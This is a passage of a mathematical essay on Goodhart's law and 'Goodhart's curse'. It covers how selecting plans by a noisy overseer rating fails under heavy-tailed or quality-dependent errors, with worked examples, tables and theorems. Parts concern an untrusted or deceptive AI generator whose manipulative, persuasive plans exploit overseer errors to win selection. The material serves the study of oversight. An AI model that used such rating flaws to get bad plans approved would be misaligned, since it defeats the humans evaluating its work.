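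This works only if the overseer knows which ratings are noisy. If Neyman's two kinds of trial are mixed without labels, a very high result is evidence that the trial was noisy, so expected quality no longer rises steadily with the result. It reaches 0.64 at a result of 2.6, drops to 0.52 at 4.5, and then rises again. In Neyman's more realistic version, where the amount of noise follows a log-normal distribution, expected quality peaks at a result of about 2.8 and never recovers. Each trial's error is normal in both versions, but the pooled errors are not, because a mixture of narrow and wide bell curves has more extreme values than a single bell curve of the same variance.

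Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Goodhart's Curse* also starts from unequal errors. In its example, five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Another five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate belongs to a losing action about 90% of the time. Yudkowsky coined the term Goodhart's curse for the combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. A powerful agent that optimises a proxy U for true values V will in effect seek out the places where U exceeds V, even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Searching more options lets the agent find larger errors.

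Shrinkage would correct the choice among those ten actions if the agent knew how uncertain each estimate was. Yudkowsky objects that this remedy assumes a correct prior and correct variances, and that a wide enough search will find any flaws in them. The objection is strong when the overseer has to guess which ratings to trust, but weak when quality and error are normal with a single error variance, because the highest-rated plan is then the best choice whatever value the overseer assigns to k. Yudkowsky concedes that, for two positively correlated normal variables, choosing the highest value of the observed one is the best strategy and will probably yield a very high value of the other.

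An overseer without a trustworthy prior can still correct the winning plan's score. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Toru Kitagawa, with a co-author, developed confidence intervals that remain valid for an option chosen because it looked best, and estimates that are as likely to be too low as too high. These methods correct the overseer's estimate of the chosen plan's quality but don't help in choosing a better plan.

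### When error and quality are correlated

An overseer's errors may be related to quality. A generous reader might exaggerate the merits of good plans, for instance, and a cautious one might mark them down. Majka and El-Mhamdi extend the normal model to these cases. Let quality and error be jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. The covariance of V with U is then a + c, the variance of U is a + b + 2c, and the earlier derivation gives

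E[V | U = u] = u·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c),

E[X | U = u] = u·(b + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Quality rises with selection whenever a + c is positive, and the gap between rating and quality grows whenever b + c is positive. Since a + c is the covariance between quality and rating, it has the same sign as the correlation the overseer measured at the start. So if quality and error are jointly normal and the rating starts out positively correlated with quality, selecting by the rating never becomes harmful, however strong the selection.

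For a + c to be negative, the errors must vary more than quality and be strongly negatively correlated with it. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of rating goes with an average drop of a quarter of a point in quality. But the correlation between rating and quality is then −0.35, which a random sample would reveal. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than error, which guarantees that a + c is positive, because the covariance cannot exceed √(ab) in size. This assumption is stronger than necessary, since a + c is also positive whenever the errors are independent of quality, whatever their variance.

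Shrinking the ratings produces the case b + c = 0, in which the gap stays at zero.

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that a negative covariance between quality and error raises the average quality of the plans above a given rating, and that a positive covariance lowers it. This is correct for a fixed threshold when quality varies more than error. But a negative covariance also squeezes the ratings together, so fewer plans reach the threshold, and the comparison is no longer at equal selection pressure. For the best of 1,000 plans, with a = 1 and b = 0.5625 as before, the effect is reversed:

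| Covariance c | Correlation of U and V | Winner's rating | Winner's quality | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.71 | 3.18 | 2.31 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 4.05 | 2.59 | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 4.77 | 2.87 | 1.90 |

The overseer who exaggerates the differences between plans has the largest gap between rating and true quality, but also finds the best plan. Exaggeration makes the differences in quality larger relative to the part of the error that is unrelated to quality, which improves the ranking even though it makes the scores less accurate.

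### Correlation among the selected plans

A high correlation across all plans does not mean a high correlation among the best-rated ones. For plans rated above a high threshold m, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the correlation between rating and quality approaches

(a + c)·√(a + b + 2c) / (m·√(ab − c²)),

which falls toward zero as m rises. In the example with independent errors and an overall correlation of 0.8, the correlation is 0.48 within the top tenth of plans by rating, 0.33 within the top thousandth and 0.24 within the top millionth. The average quality of the same groups rises from 1.40 to 2.69 to 3.96.

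El-Mhamdi and Hoang used this correlation to judge whether a measure stays reliable under optimisation. The rating fails that test here, even though this is the "benign" case, in which selection keeps finding better plans. The rating works well for choosing a shortlist but poorly for ranking the plans on it.

Gregory Lewis (2015), in *Why the tails come apart*, describes the same pattern in sports. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest people are not the best players, and the fastest servers in tennis are not the best players. Lewis thinks extremes of traits such as height or speed commonly have hidden drawbacks, but he shows that the pattern appears without them. In a scatter plot of two correlated quantities, the points usually form an ellipse, which has no corner where both quantities reach their maximum together.

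Lewis also gives a numerical example in which wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and normally distributed. If ten people are four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, about 500 are three above it. The ten are richer on average, but among as many as 500 people, some will probably also be two standard deviations above the mean in conscientiousness, making them richer than a typical member of the ten. Similarly, the best plan probably has a rating somewhat below the top. In the best-of-1,000 example, the top-rated plan has an average quality of 2.59, and about five of the thousand plans would typically be better than a plan of that quality.

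The laboratory cannot tell which five those are. Lewis accordingly says that the top estimate remains the best bet and that the main lesson is to be less confident in it. (One figure in the essay needs correcting. Lewis says that with an R-square of 0.5, someone four standard deviations up on the predictor should be two up on the outcome. That holds for a correlation of 0.5. An R-square of 0.5 means a correlation of 0.71, and the expected outcome is then 2.8 standard deviations up.)

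A reader's comment on the original posting of *Why the tails come apart* describes a related effect, Berkson's paradox. If a diagonal line cuts off the top right corner of a scatter plot, the points in that corner can show a negative correlation even when the whole plot shows a positive one. The same happens to quality and error when an overseer keeps only plans whose sum, U, is high, because a plan of modest quality can pass only with a large error in its favour. In the example with independent errors, the correlation between quality and error is zero across all plans and about −0.86 within the top thousandth. An overseer who audited only the winners would find that the worst of them had the most inflated ratings, and might conclude that bad plans are especially good at fooling the overseer. To test this, the overseer would also have to audit rejected plans.

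## Errors that are independent of quality

Normally distributed errors are a favourable special case. If an overseer's errors are independent of quality but large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the average quality of the selected plans can stop improving as selection gets stronger, or can rise at first and then fall back to where it started. But as long as the residual X is independent of true quality V, selecting on the rating cannot do worse on average than picking a plan at random.

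To see why, suppose the laboratory keeps plans rated t or higher, and consider only the plans that the overseer misjudged by the same amount x. Such a plan passes if V ≥ t − x, so within this group the threshold removes the worst plans and keeps the best. Because X and V are independent, every group starts with the same average quality, E[V]. The survivors of each group therefore average at least E[V], and so do all the survivors together:

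E[V | U ≥ t] ≥ E[V].

The same holds for best-of-n and for reweighting, because any rule that favours higher ratings is a mixture of threshold rules. It may not hold among plans that share the same rating. Suppose quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the overseer overrates a random half of all plans by ten points. Nearly every plan rated exactly 8 then has a quality of −2, but the average quality of all plans rated 8 or more is slightly above zero.

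### Two theorems about tails

In his article on Goodhart's curse, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for it. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa studied the case of independent errors in a blog post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, and its sequel. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, a later paper by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), contains the published theorems and also proves counterparts for training under a KL penalty.

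The heavy-tail theorem gives conditions under which very strong selection achieves nothing. Quality must have a finite mean, the errors must be subexponential, and quality's upper tail must be lighter than the errors' by more than a linear factor. That last condition means that for some p > 1,

tᵖ·P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows.

Then E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V] as the threshold rises.

Errors are subexponential if, for two independent errors X₁ and X₂ with the same distribution as X, the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows. The limit is 2 because a very large total almost always comes from one very large error, which could be either of the two. For exponential errors with a mean of 1, the ratio is 1 + x, which grows without limit because many pairs of moderate errors reach the same total. Log-normal errors, power-law errors, and errors whose tail falls like e^(−xᵃ),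 with a between 0 and 1, are all subexponential.

This condition is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail, and the difference matters when the possible errors are separated by large gaps. For example, let the error equal 2ⁿ with probability 2/3ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, and let quality be standard normal. The errors have a heavy tail, but the average quality of plans rated above a threshold doesn't converge as the threshold rises. It rises to about 0.44 each time the threshold passes a power of two, then falls almost to zero before the next.

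The linear factor arises because a plan that reaches a rating of t on quality alone is worth about t. Such plans affect the average unless they are rarer than overrated plans by more than a factor of t. If P(X > t) falls like t⁻³ and P(V > t) like t⁻³·⁵, almost all the plans that pass a high enough threshold are ordinary and overrated, but the few excellent ones are good enough that average quality still grows roughly like √t. If P(V > t) instead falls like t⁻⁵, the excellent plans are too rare to affect the average, which returns to its starting value as t grows.

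The light-tail theorem covers the opposite case, in which P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches zero as t rises. Normal errors satisfy this condition. If quality also has a finite mean but no upper limit, E[V | U ≥ t] grows without limit. The proof compares plans on either side of a quality level c. A plan worth less than c passes only if its error exceeds t − c, while a plan worth more than c + 1 passes whenever its error exceeds t − c − 1. As t rises, errors above t − c become arbitrarily rare relative to errors above t − c − 1, so the share of passing plans worth less than c approaches zero, whatever c is.

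Exponential tails lie between the cases the two theorems cover, because each extra point of error reduces its probability by the same factor. If quality is normal with a variance of 1 and the errors' tail decays like e^(−x/b), average quality rises and levels off at 1/b.

### The cheapest route to a high rating

A plan can get a high rating from quality, error, or a mix of both, and which is most common depends on the tails of the quality and error distributions. Suppose quality and error are both standard normal. A plan rated 6 is then about 8,100 times as likely to have a quality of 3 and an error of 3 as to have a quality of 0 and an error of 6. The density in a normal tail falls by a larger factor with each additional standard deviation (fewer than 1% of values above 4 standard deviations also exceed 5), so two moderate values are more likely than one extreme value.

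If both densities are instead proportional to e^(−√|x|), which has a heavy tail, the even split is now about a third as likely as the route through error alone. For a rating of 100, it is about 63 times less likely. The highest-rated plans get nearly all of their rating from either quality or error, and when the two have the same distribution, each is the source about half the time. If the errors are spread twice as widely as quality, the route through error is more likely than the route through quality by a factor that grows without limit as the rating rises. For densities of the form e^(−|x|ᶜ), the most likely route changes from a mix of quality and error to one of them alone as c falls below 1, the exponential case.

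Thomas and Kwa illustrate the heavy-tail theorem with errors whose density is e^(−2√|x|) and a quality distribution with slightly lighter tails, which fall like e^(−|v|⁰·⁸). The average quality of the plans that pass rises from zero to a peak of about 2.8 when the threshold is near 8 and a little under 2% of plans pass. It then falls to about 1.5 at a threshold of 20, 0.6 at 50 and 0.3 at 150. Near the peak, a good share of the plans that pass are rated highly because they are good. Such plans still exist at higher thresholds, but overrated ordinary plans increasingly outnumber them.

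The proof of the theorem makes this precise. A plan of quality v passes with probability P(X > t − v), so average quality among the survivors is an average of v with those probabilities as weights. Kwa and Thomas choose a boundary h that grows with t, but slowly, and divide plans into four groups by quality:

- **Below −h.** These plans were rare to begin with, and they need an even larger error than the others to pass. Their contribution vanishes.
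- **Between −h and h.** Most plans are here. A subexponential tail is so flat far out that an error above t − h is hardly more likely than one above t + h. All these plans pass at nearly the same rate, so selection leaves their mix of good and bad unchanged.
- **Between h and t − h.** These plans need both substantial quality and a substantial error. With subexponential errors, that combination is much rarer than one huge error.
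- **Above t − h.** These plans pass almost entirely on quality and are worth about t or more, but the linear-factor condition makes them too rare to raise the average.

Only the second group still counts when t is large, and its average quality is close to that of the starting distribution.

### When quality has a ceiling

Many objectives have a best possible outcome, such as a correct proof or a program that passes all its tests. Gui and colleagues prove that when quality has a maximum and the error is independent of quality, strong selection leads to one of three results. Which one occurs depends on the error's hazard slope, the rate at which the logarithm of its density falls.

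Suppose two plans have the same rating but one is a point better than the other. The better plan's error must be a point smaller. If the density of errors falls steeply at that size, the smaller error is much more probable, so the rating is good evidence for the better plan. If the density is nearly flat there, the two errors are about equally probable, and the rating says almost nothing about which plan is better. Let λ* be the limit of the hazard slope for very large errors. Average quality at the top of the ratings then approaches

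E[V·e^(λ*V)] / E[e^(λ*V)].

Reweighting by true quality at strength λ* would produce this same average. Unlimited selection on the rating therefore has the same effect on the average as a limited amount of selection on quality, set by λ*.

| Errors | Hazard slope at a large error x | Average quality approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation σ | x/σ², which grows without limit | the best attainable quality |
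| Laplace, scale b | 1/b, which is constant | a plateau between the starting average and the best |
| Student's t, ν degrees of freedom | about (ν + 1)/x, which falls to zero | the starting average |

(The Laplace distribution is a two-sided exponential, with density proportional to e^(−|x|/b). Student's t is bell-shaped like the normal distribution but has power-law tails, which are heavier when ν is smaller.)

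Suppose, for example, that 20% of plans succeed (V = 1), the rest fail (V = 0), and the errors follow a Laplace distribution with b = 1. Before the rating is known, the odds of success are 0.25. A successful plan rated s has an error of s − 1, and a failed one has an error of s. For any rating above 1, the smaller error is e times as probable, so the odds become 0.25 × 2.718 = 0.68, which is a 40% chance of success. The chance is the same for a plan rated 1.1 as for one rated 20. About a quarter of all plans are rated above 1, and a stricter cutoff does not improve the chance of success. Choosing the highest-rated of 20 plans already comes within half a percentage point of this 40% limit, and choosing from a million plans cannot exceed it. More accurate ratings would raise the limit, to 65% if b were halved.

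With normal errors of the same standard deviation, the chance of success keeps rising with the rating, but slowly. It reaches 90% at a rating of about 7.7, which roughly one plan in four million receives.

Whether expected quality ever falls as more plans are compared depends on the tail of the error distribution. With Student's t errors, expected quality peaks at a finite number of plans. When half of all plans succeed, Gui and colleagues calculate that the best number to compare is 5 for ν = 1, 11 for ν = 3 and between 22 and 24 for ν = 5. Tripling the size of the errors lowers these peaks but barely changes where they occur. In simulations with uniformly distributed quality, t errors with ν between 2.5 and 6 produced a decline within 512 plans at every correlation tested, from 0.5 to 0.95, though the correlation affected how soon and how far quality fell. Neither normal errors nor t errors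 with ν = 30 produced a decline within 512 plans, although the theorem guarantees an eventual decline for ν = 30.

Gui and colleagues also show that if the hazard slope never decreases as the error grows, expected quality never falls as the rating rises, whatever the distribution of quality. Normal and Laplace errors both meet this condition. If the slope decreases anywhere, expected quality falls as the rating rises for some mix of good and bad plans.

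### How selective is too selective?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang judge a rating by its correlation with quality among the selected plans. When errors are independent, the sign of that correlation depends on how far plans overshoot the threshold. A plan of quality g passes a threshold m if its error is at least m − g, so a worse plan needs a larger error. With exponential errors, the expected overshoot doesn't depend on the size of the required error, so the correlation is exactly zero once the threshold is high enough. With normal errors, the expected overshoot shrinks as the required error grows, so better plans still tend to score higher.

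Power-law errors have the opposite effect. If their density falls like x^(−β), a passing plan of quality g exceeds the threshold m by an average of (m − g)/(β − 2), which is greatest for the worst plans. With β = 3.5 and a threshold of 5, passing plans of quality 0 have an average rating of 8.3, while those of quality 1 average 7.7. The correlation between rating and quality among passing plans is negative, and it can be as low as −0.5 when errors are small and quality is uniformly distributed.

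El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from the power-law case. They advise against keeping a smaller fraction of plans than about ε = √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between rating and quality over all plans. ε is also the standard deviation of the errors divided by that of quality. The minimum fraction is roughly half of all plans when the correlation is 0.9, and 14% when it is 0.99. To select the top 1% safely, an overseer would need a correlation of 0.99995.

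That number is only an order-of-magnitude guide, and it marks the point where quality starts to decline, not the point where selection becomes useless. In the model behind it, quality is uniform between 0 and 1. For small errors, average quality then peaks when the fraction kept equals the errors' standard deviation, which is ε/√12. By this calculation a correlation of about 0.9994 is enough for the top 1%. The decline is also gradual. At a correlation of 0.99 with β = 3.5:

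| Plans kept | Average quality |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 4% (the peak) | 0.96 |
| Top 1% | 0.94 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.83 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.67 |

If quality and errors are both normally distributed, the average quality of the plans that pass never declines as selection gets stricter. In that case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a rating with the same correlation of 0.99 stays informative among those plans until only about one plan in 50 billion passes.

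They also study quality and errors that both follow power laws. If quality has the heavier tail, the correlation between rating and quality among the surviving plans approaches 1, so the rating becomes almost perfect at the top. If the errors have the heavier tail, they report that the correlation turns negative, but this holds only when the errors' tail is heavier by more than a linear factor, the same boundary as in the heavy-tail theorem. Their formula contains a constant that they describe as positive, but it changes sign at this boundary. If the errors' tail is heavier by less than that, the correlation stays positive and average quality keeps growing. Even beyond the boundary, the trouble may appear only under very strict selection, and in one of their examples it appears only when about one plan in four million passes.

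For log-normal errors they have no proof, only a numerical result in which average quality rises, falls and rises again, and they caution that the computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, it cannot last, because log-normal errors are subexponential and so, by the heavy-tail theorem, average quality eventually returns to where it started.

A small simulation in the same paper shows how large the loss can be. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever the user has already seen, and the measure used to choose the algorithm underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The candidate with the highest measure scored 986 on the true goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539. The errors appeared to have a heavy tail, but they were not independent of quality, so the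 theorems do not directly explain the result.

### Is a return to the average "catastrophic"?

A reader of Thomas and Kwa's posts objected to their name for the heavy-tail result, "catastrophic Goodhart". The reader argued that a catastrophe should be much worse than average, whereas here the laboratory only ends up back at the average. An AI company might even read the theorem as reassurance that, at worst, optimising a flawed rating does no harm.

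One of the authors replied that the name was meant to echo "catastrophic forgetting", in which a machine-learning model loses its ability at one task after training on another. Such a model has lost everything it learned, but it does no worse than an untrained one. The authors had not studied outcomes worse than the starting average because independence rules them out. They had wanted to show that selection can fail even when errors are independent of quality, although they considered extremal Goodhart more important overall.

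The reply also questioned whether the starting average is harmless. If safety training achieves nothing, a language model behaves as badly as it did before, which its developer would count as a failure. A typical action by a very capable system might leave the world in a random and irreversible state.

Other researchers define "catastrophe" more strictly. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses the term when an agent that maximises a flawed reward gets a worse result than it would have by acting without any information about the goal. By that standard, no independent error is catastrophic. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct errors that are not independent of quality. These errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, but they have heavier tails for worse plans. As selection increases, the average quality of the selected plans then falls without limit.

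The theorem describes wasted effort, not harm caused by selection, but whether the waste matters depends on the generator. If most of its plans are merely useless, ending up with an average one only wastes the laboratory's search. If most are dangerous, the laboratory will probably carry out a dangerous plan, with unusual confidence because the plan's rating is so high.

### Ratings with light-tailed errors

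Thomas and Kwa had in mind asking an untrusted AI for alignment research and keeping the proposals that people rate highest. Nobody knows whether the quality of such proposals is heavy-tailed, so they recommend making sure that the errors in the ratings are light-tailed. This requirement differs from accuracy. An overseer whose errors are normal with a standard deviation of five points meets it despite being wrong about nearly every plan, while an overseer who is exactly right about 999 plans in 1,000 fails it if the errors on the remaining one follow a power law.

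The requirement is weaker if quality has a heavy tail. A reader commenting on *How much do you believe your results* points out that if the best intervention is ten standard deviations better than the mean, normally distributed errors hardly affect the estimate of its quality. This agrees with El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result for power laws, in which the highest ratings become nearly perfect measures of quality when quality has a heavier tail than the errors.

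Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded rating also prevents the return to the average. Suppose the overseer caps all ratings at c. Every plan that would have scored higher now ties at c, so a large search picks one of them at random, and its expected quality stays at E[V | U ≥ c] however many plans the laboratory compares. In Thomas and Kwa's example, a cap of 8 would hold average quality at about 2.8. But the overseer has to know where to set the cap, and the cap hides real differences among the best plans. In Kwa and colleagues' example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

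An overseer with a set of plans known to be bad can check whether the rating errors have a heavy tail. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the fraction of these plans rated above each level. The curve keeps getting steeper if the errors are normal, becomes a straight line if their tail is exponential, and flattens if the tail is heavy.

The plot cannot show what happens above the highest ratings in the sample. Gui and colleagues prove that mixing in any share of power-law errors, however small, eventually brings average quality back to its starting value. If one error in 100,000 is a power-law error, the expected quality of the highest-rated of 100 plans changes by at most 0.1% of the range of quality. No realistic test would detect that change, but a search through millions of plans would encounter such errors.

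Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot know the tail of the error in advance, because they cannot write down the true goal. They also argue that a light tail is unlikely, because the error can grow along any dimension the rating ignores. They conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. The contamination result supports the first claim, since no finite sample can establish the shape of a tail. The claim that light tails are unlikely is a conjecture about real ratings, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly appeared to have light tails.

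## Errors that depend on quality

Selecting plans by rating can do no worse on average than choosing at random if the overseer's errors are independent of quality. A reviewer of Thomas and Kwa's blog post thought this assumption implausible. The reviewer argued that an expert can ordinarily judge a proposal for making AI safe, but that superhumanly clever manipulation in the proposal would make that judgment unreliable. The manipulation makes the plan bad and also leads the overseer to rate it highly.

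Another reader objected to splitting the rating U into true quality V plus an error X at all. Any two functions can be split this way, and because X = U − V is computed from V, there is no reason to expect X and V to be independent. If U and V are completely unrelated, for example, the covariance of X and V is −Var(V), and the worst plans tend to have the largest errors.

One author replied that a rating is an estimator's best guess at quality, not an arbitrary function. Some properties of a plan raise its rating and also make it good, such as a solution to the problem of shutting an AI down safely. Others raise the rating without making the plan better, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone. If the two kinds of property occur independently and their effects add up, the rating is the sum of quality and an independent error. The author also expected that anything producing a very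 large error would be specialised for that, such as a trick that gets the overseer to type a huge number into the rating box, and would have little effect on quality either way. The author called this a reasonable toy model, but said real ratings probably violate its assumptions.

The argument from separate properties is reasonable for ordinary plans. It is weaker for a deceptive generator, which has the most incentive to add persuasive tricks to its bad plans. The appeal to a best guess shows that errors are uncorrelated with the rating, not that they are independent of quality. If U is the best possible estimate of V, it shrinks toward the mean, so it underrates the best plans and overrates the worst. Its errors are therefore negatively correlated with V. Such a rating is harmless, because plans rated u have an average quality of exactly u.

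*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* acknowledges that rating errors will not be independent of true quality. Complicated or heavily optimised plans are likely to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate. Some very good plans may be easier to evaluate, such as formal proofs, which a computer can check. Both examples concern the size of the errors at each level of quality, not their direction, but differences in size alone can make selection harmful.

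### An unbiased rating that selects the worst plans

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* includes an exercise to find a rating that is right on average at every level of quality, but under which stronger selection makes the average selected plan worse without limit. In the solution given in the post's sequel, true quality V has the density ½e^(−|v|), so good and bad plans are equally common and extreme ones are exponentially rare. The overseer rates every plan with v ≥ 0 exactly right. For a plan with v < 0, a coin toss decides whether the error is v² − v, which makes the rating v², or −(v² − v). A plan worth −3, for example, has an error of 12 or −12, so the overseer rates it either 9 or −15.

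The correlation between rating and quality is easy to find. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so its covariance with quality is zero, and the covariance of U and V is just the variance of V, which is 2. Writing w for −v, the variance of the error is

E[X²] = ½ ∫₀^∞ (w² + w)² e^(−w) dw = ½(24 + 12 + 2) = 19.

The rating's variance is therefore 2 + 19 = 21, and the correlation is 2/√(2 × 21), or about 0.31.

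Now suppose the laboratory keeps plans rated t or higher, for some positive t. A good plan passes if its quality is at least t. Such plans make up ½e^(−t) of the total, and their average quality is t + 1, because an exponential tail extends one unit on average beyond any cut-off. A bad plan passes if its quality is −√t or lower and the coin falls in its favour. Such plans make up ¼e^(−√t) of the total, and their average quality is −(√t + 1). Combining the two groups gives

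E[V | U ≥ t] = [2(t + 1)e^(−t) − (√t + 1)e^(−√t)] / [2e^(−t) + e^(−√t)].

As t grows, e^(−√t) shrinks far more slowly than e^(−t), so almost all of the selected plans are eventually bad ones, and the average quality of the selection falls toward minus infinity, roughly as −√t.

| Threshold | Share of plans that pass | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 28% | 0.67 |
| 2.65 | 8% | 0.00 |
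| 10 | 1.1% | −4.1 |
| 30 | 0.1% | −6.5 |
| 100 | 0.001% | −11.0 |

Light selection helps, and average quality peaks at about 0.67 when a quarter of the plans pass. Once fewer than about 8% pass, the laboratory would do better to pick a plan at random.

An overseer could easily miss this in an audit, because sorting a sample of plans by true quality would show no bias at any level. Sorting the same plans by rating would expose the problem. Plans rated 3 have an average true quality of 1.4, those rated 6 average −0.6, and those rated 9 average −2.7.

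The errors on plans of any one quality take only two values, so the heavy tail appears only when plans of all qualities are pooled. The same construction works for any distribution of quality that has a finite mean and no lower limit, provided the errors grow fast enough as plans get worse. It is also enough for the errors on bad plans to have heavier tails without varying more, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's construction.

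### Smaller errors on the best plans

In the discussion of the post, the authors gave a second example, in which quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For plans with quality between −1 and 1, the overseer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The overseer rates all other plans perfectly.

If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 for every plan, average quality would rise by a fifth of a point for each extra point of rating, and it would keep rising without limit as selection got stronger. The overseer in the example is more accurate, because it makes no errors on the best and worst plans, but the average quality of the highest-rated plans now has a limit.

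The authors put the limit at 0, the average of the starting distribution. It appears to be 1. A plan of quality v between −1 and 1 needs an error of t − v to receive a rating of t, and the density of that error is proportional to

e^(−(t−v)²/8) = e^(−t²/8) · e^(tv/4) · e^(−v²/8).

The first factor is the same for every plan, and the last changes little over so short a range. The middle factor is larger for better plans, increasingly so as the rating rises. As t grows, nearly all the plans from this range that are rated t have a quality close to 1. The only other plans rated t have a quality of t, and their density, proportional to e^(−t²/2), is far smaller. So the average quality of plans rated t approaches 1.

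As ratings rise, average quality approaches its limit slowly, first falling and then recovering. It is about 0.9 for plans rated 1.7, because many are good plans rated correctly. It drops to 0.3 for plans rated 4, most of which are ordinary plans with large rating errors, and recovers only to 0.56 for plans rated 10.

The authors concluded that success with light-tailed errors can be fragile, because it depends on the overseer making large mistakes about the best plans too. This conclusion still holds after the correction. When the overseer is equally prone to error on all plans, a plan rated 10 has an average quality of 2, and the other 8 points are error. Selection then finds good plans because the overseer overrates them as readily as ordinary ones. If the overseer didn't overrate excellent plans, their ratings would reflect only their quality, and they would lose to ordinary plans that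 the overseer had greatly overrated.

### Selection finds the noisiest ratings

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which they call "scale beats shift". Suppose quality v lies in a bounded range, and the errors at each v are normal with mean zero and a standard deviation σ(v) that varies continuously with v. If σ is largest at a single level of quality, the average quality of the highest-rated plans approaches that level as selection becomes more extreme. So if the overseer's ratings are noisiest for bad plans, choosing only the very highest-rated plans means choosing bad ones.

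To see why, compare how probable a rating of s is at different levels of quality. The logarithm of its density is

−s²/(2σ(v)²) + s·v/σ(v)² − v²/(2σ(v)²) − log σ(v) + constant.

When s is very large, the first term matters most because it grows in proportion to s², and it depends on quality only through the size of the errors, σ. The second term depends on quality directly but grows only in proportion to s. If σ is the same for all plans, the first term is too, and the second favours the best plans. Any difference in σ outweighs that advantage once s is large enough.

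Suppose that half of all plans succeed (V = 1) and half fail (V = 0), and that the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for successful plans and 1.5 for failed ones.

| Rating | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 37% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 6 | 2% |

A rating of 5 requires an upward error of four standard deviations for a successful plan, but only 3.3 for a failed one. Only about one plan in 4,300 is rated 5 or higher, so a small search would seldom find one.

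Gui and colleagues simulated the effect with quality spread evenly between −√3 and √3, which gives it an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one set of simulations, the errors shrank as quality rose, and ratings of the worst plans were about 7.4 times as noisy as ratings of the best. When the correlation between rating and quality was 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, the average quality of the selected plan peaked at searches of 4, 6, 12 and 32 plans respectively and then fell. At 0.9 and 0.95 there was no clear decline by 512 plans, the largest search simulated, although the theorem guarantees one eventually.

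Quality fell furthest from its peak, by 1.939, at a correlation of 0.5. No plan in the simulation was worth more than √3, or 1.732, so that search must have ended with worse plans than a random choice would give. At a correlation of 0.8 the fall was 0.600, yet an overseer who tested the rating on random pairs of plans would have found that it ordered them correctly about five times in six (a rank accuracy of 0.828). In a second set of simulations, where the ratings of the best plans were the noisiest, quality was highest with 512 plans at all six correlations.

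These results change how the two concessions in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* should be read. Precise ratings for good plans are harmful when combined with noisy ratings for bad ones, so it is not reassuring in itself that some very good plans are easy to evaluate. A proof checker avoids this problem because it rejects invalid proofs as reliably as it accepts valid ones. An overseer who can tell which plans are hard to rate could also shrink those plans' ratings more than the others, or refuse to consider those plans. The overseer can do neither if the noise in a plan's rating depends only on the plan's unknown quality.

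The other concession was that plans with large effects are harder to evaluate. Gui and colleagues consider a rating of the form V(1 + ε), where V is true quality and ε is normal, so the error grows in proportion to the size of the effect, good or bad. If the most harmful plan does more harm than the best plan does good, extreme selection chooses the most harmful plan. If the two are equally far from zero, their ratings are equally noisy, and the best plan is favoured because its true quality is higher. Accordingly, simulations with symmetric distributions of quality found no decline. Large errors on high-stakes plans therefore make selection harmful only if bad plans are more likely than good ones to receive the very highest ratings.

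For plans that either succeed or fail, this comparison doesn't require assuming normal errors or independence. The odds of success at a given rating are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of that rating's density among successful plans to its density among failed ones. Gui and colleagues use this ratio to work out which group supplies the highest-rated plans. It is the group whose ratings have the heavier tail or, if the tails have the same shape, the group whose ratings are more spread out. Quality decides only if the spread is also the same. Failed plans can therefore make up most of the highest-rated plans even when successful plans usually score higher.

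An overseer can estimate the ratio of densities for tasks with checkable answers, provided the sample contains enough highly rated plans. A reader of the posts concluded that without independence we can predict almost nothing and anyone could justify almost any outcome, which is true if nothing is known about the errors.

### Large errors on worthless plans

Majka and El-Mhamdi combine dependence with a heavy tail. In their example, quality is exponentially distributed with a mean of 1, so the worst possible plan is worth 0. The worse a plan is, the larger its error tends to be. For a plan of quality v, the chance that the error exceeds x is

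e^(−v·((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)), for x ≥ η,

where η is the smallest possible error and b sets how fast the tail falls. Over all plans, the errors follow a power law in which P(X > x) = (η/x)^(b−1). A larger b means a lighter tail, although it remains a power law.

To find the quality of plans with an error above x, multiply that chance by the density of quality, e^(−v). The result is e^(−v·(x/η)^(b−1)), which has the shape of an exponential distribution with a mean of (η/x)^(b−1). So the larger the error, the closer the plan is to worthless. When the threshold m is high enough, nearly every plan that passes does so through error alone, and Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that

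E[V | U > m] ≈ (η/m)^(b−1).

Average quality falls to its minimum. If the errors had the same distribution but were independent of quality, average quality would return to its starting value of 1.

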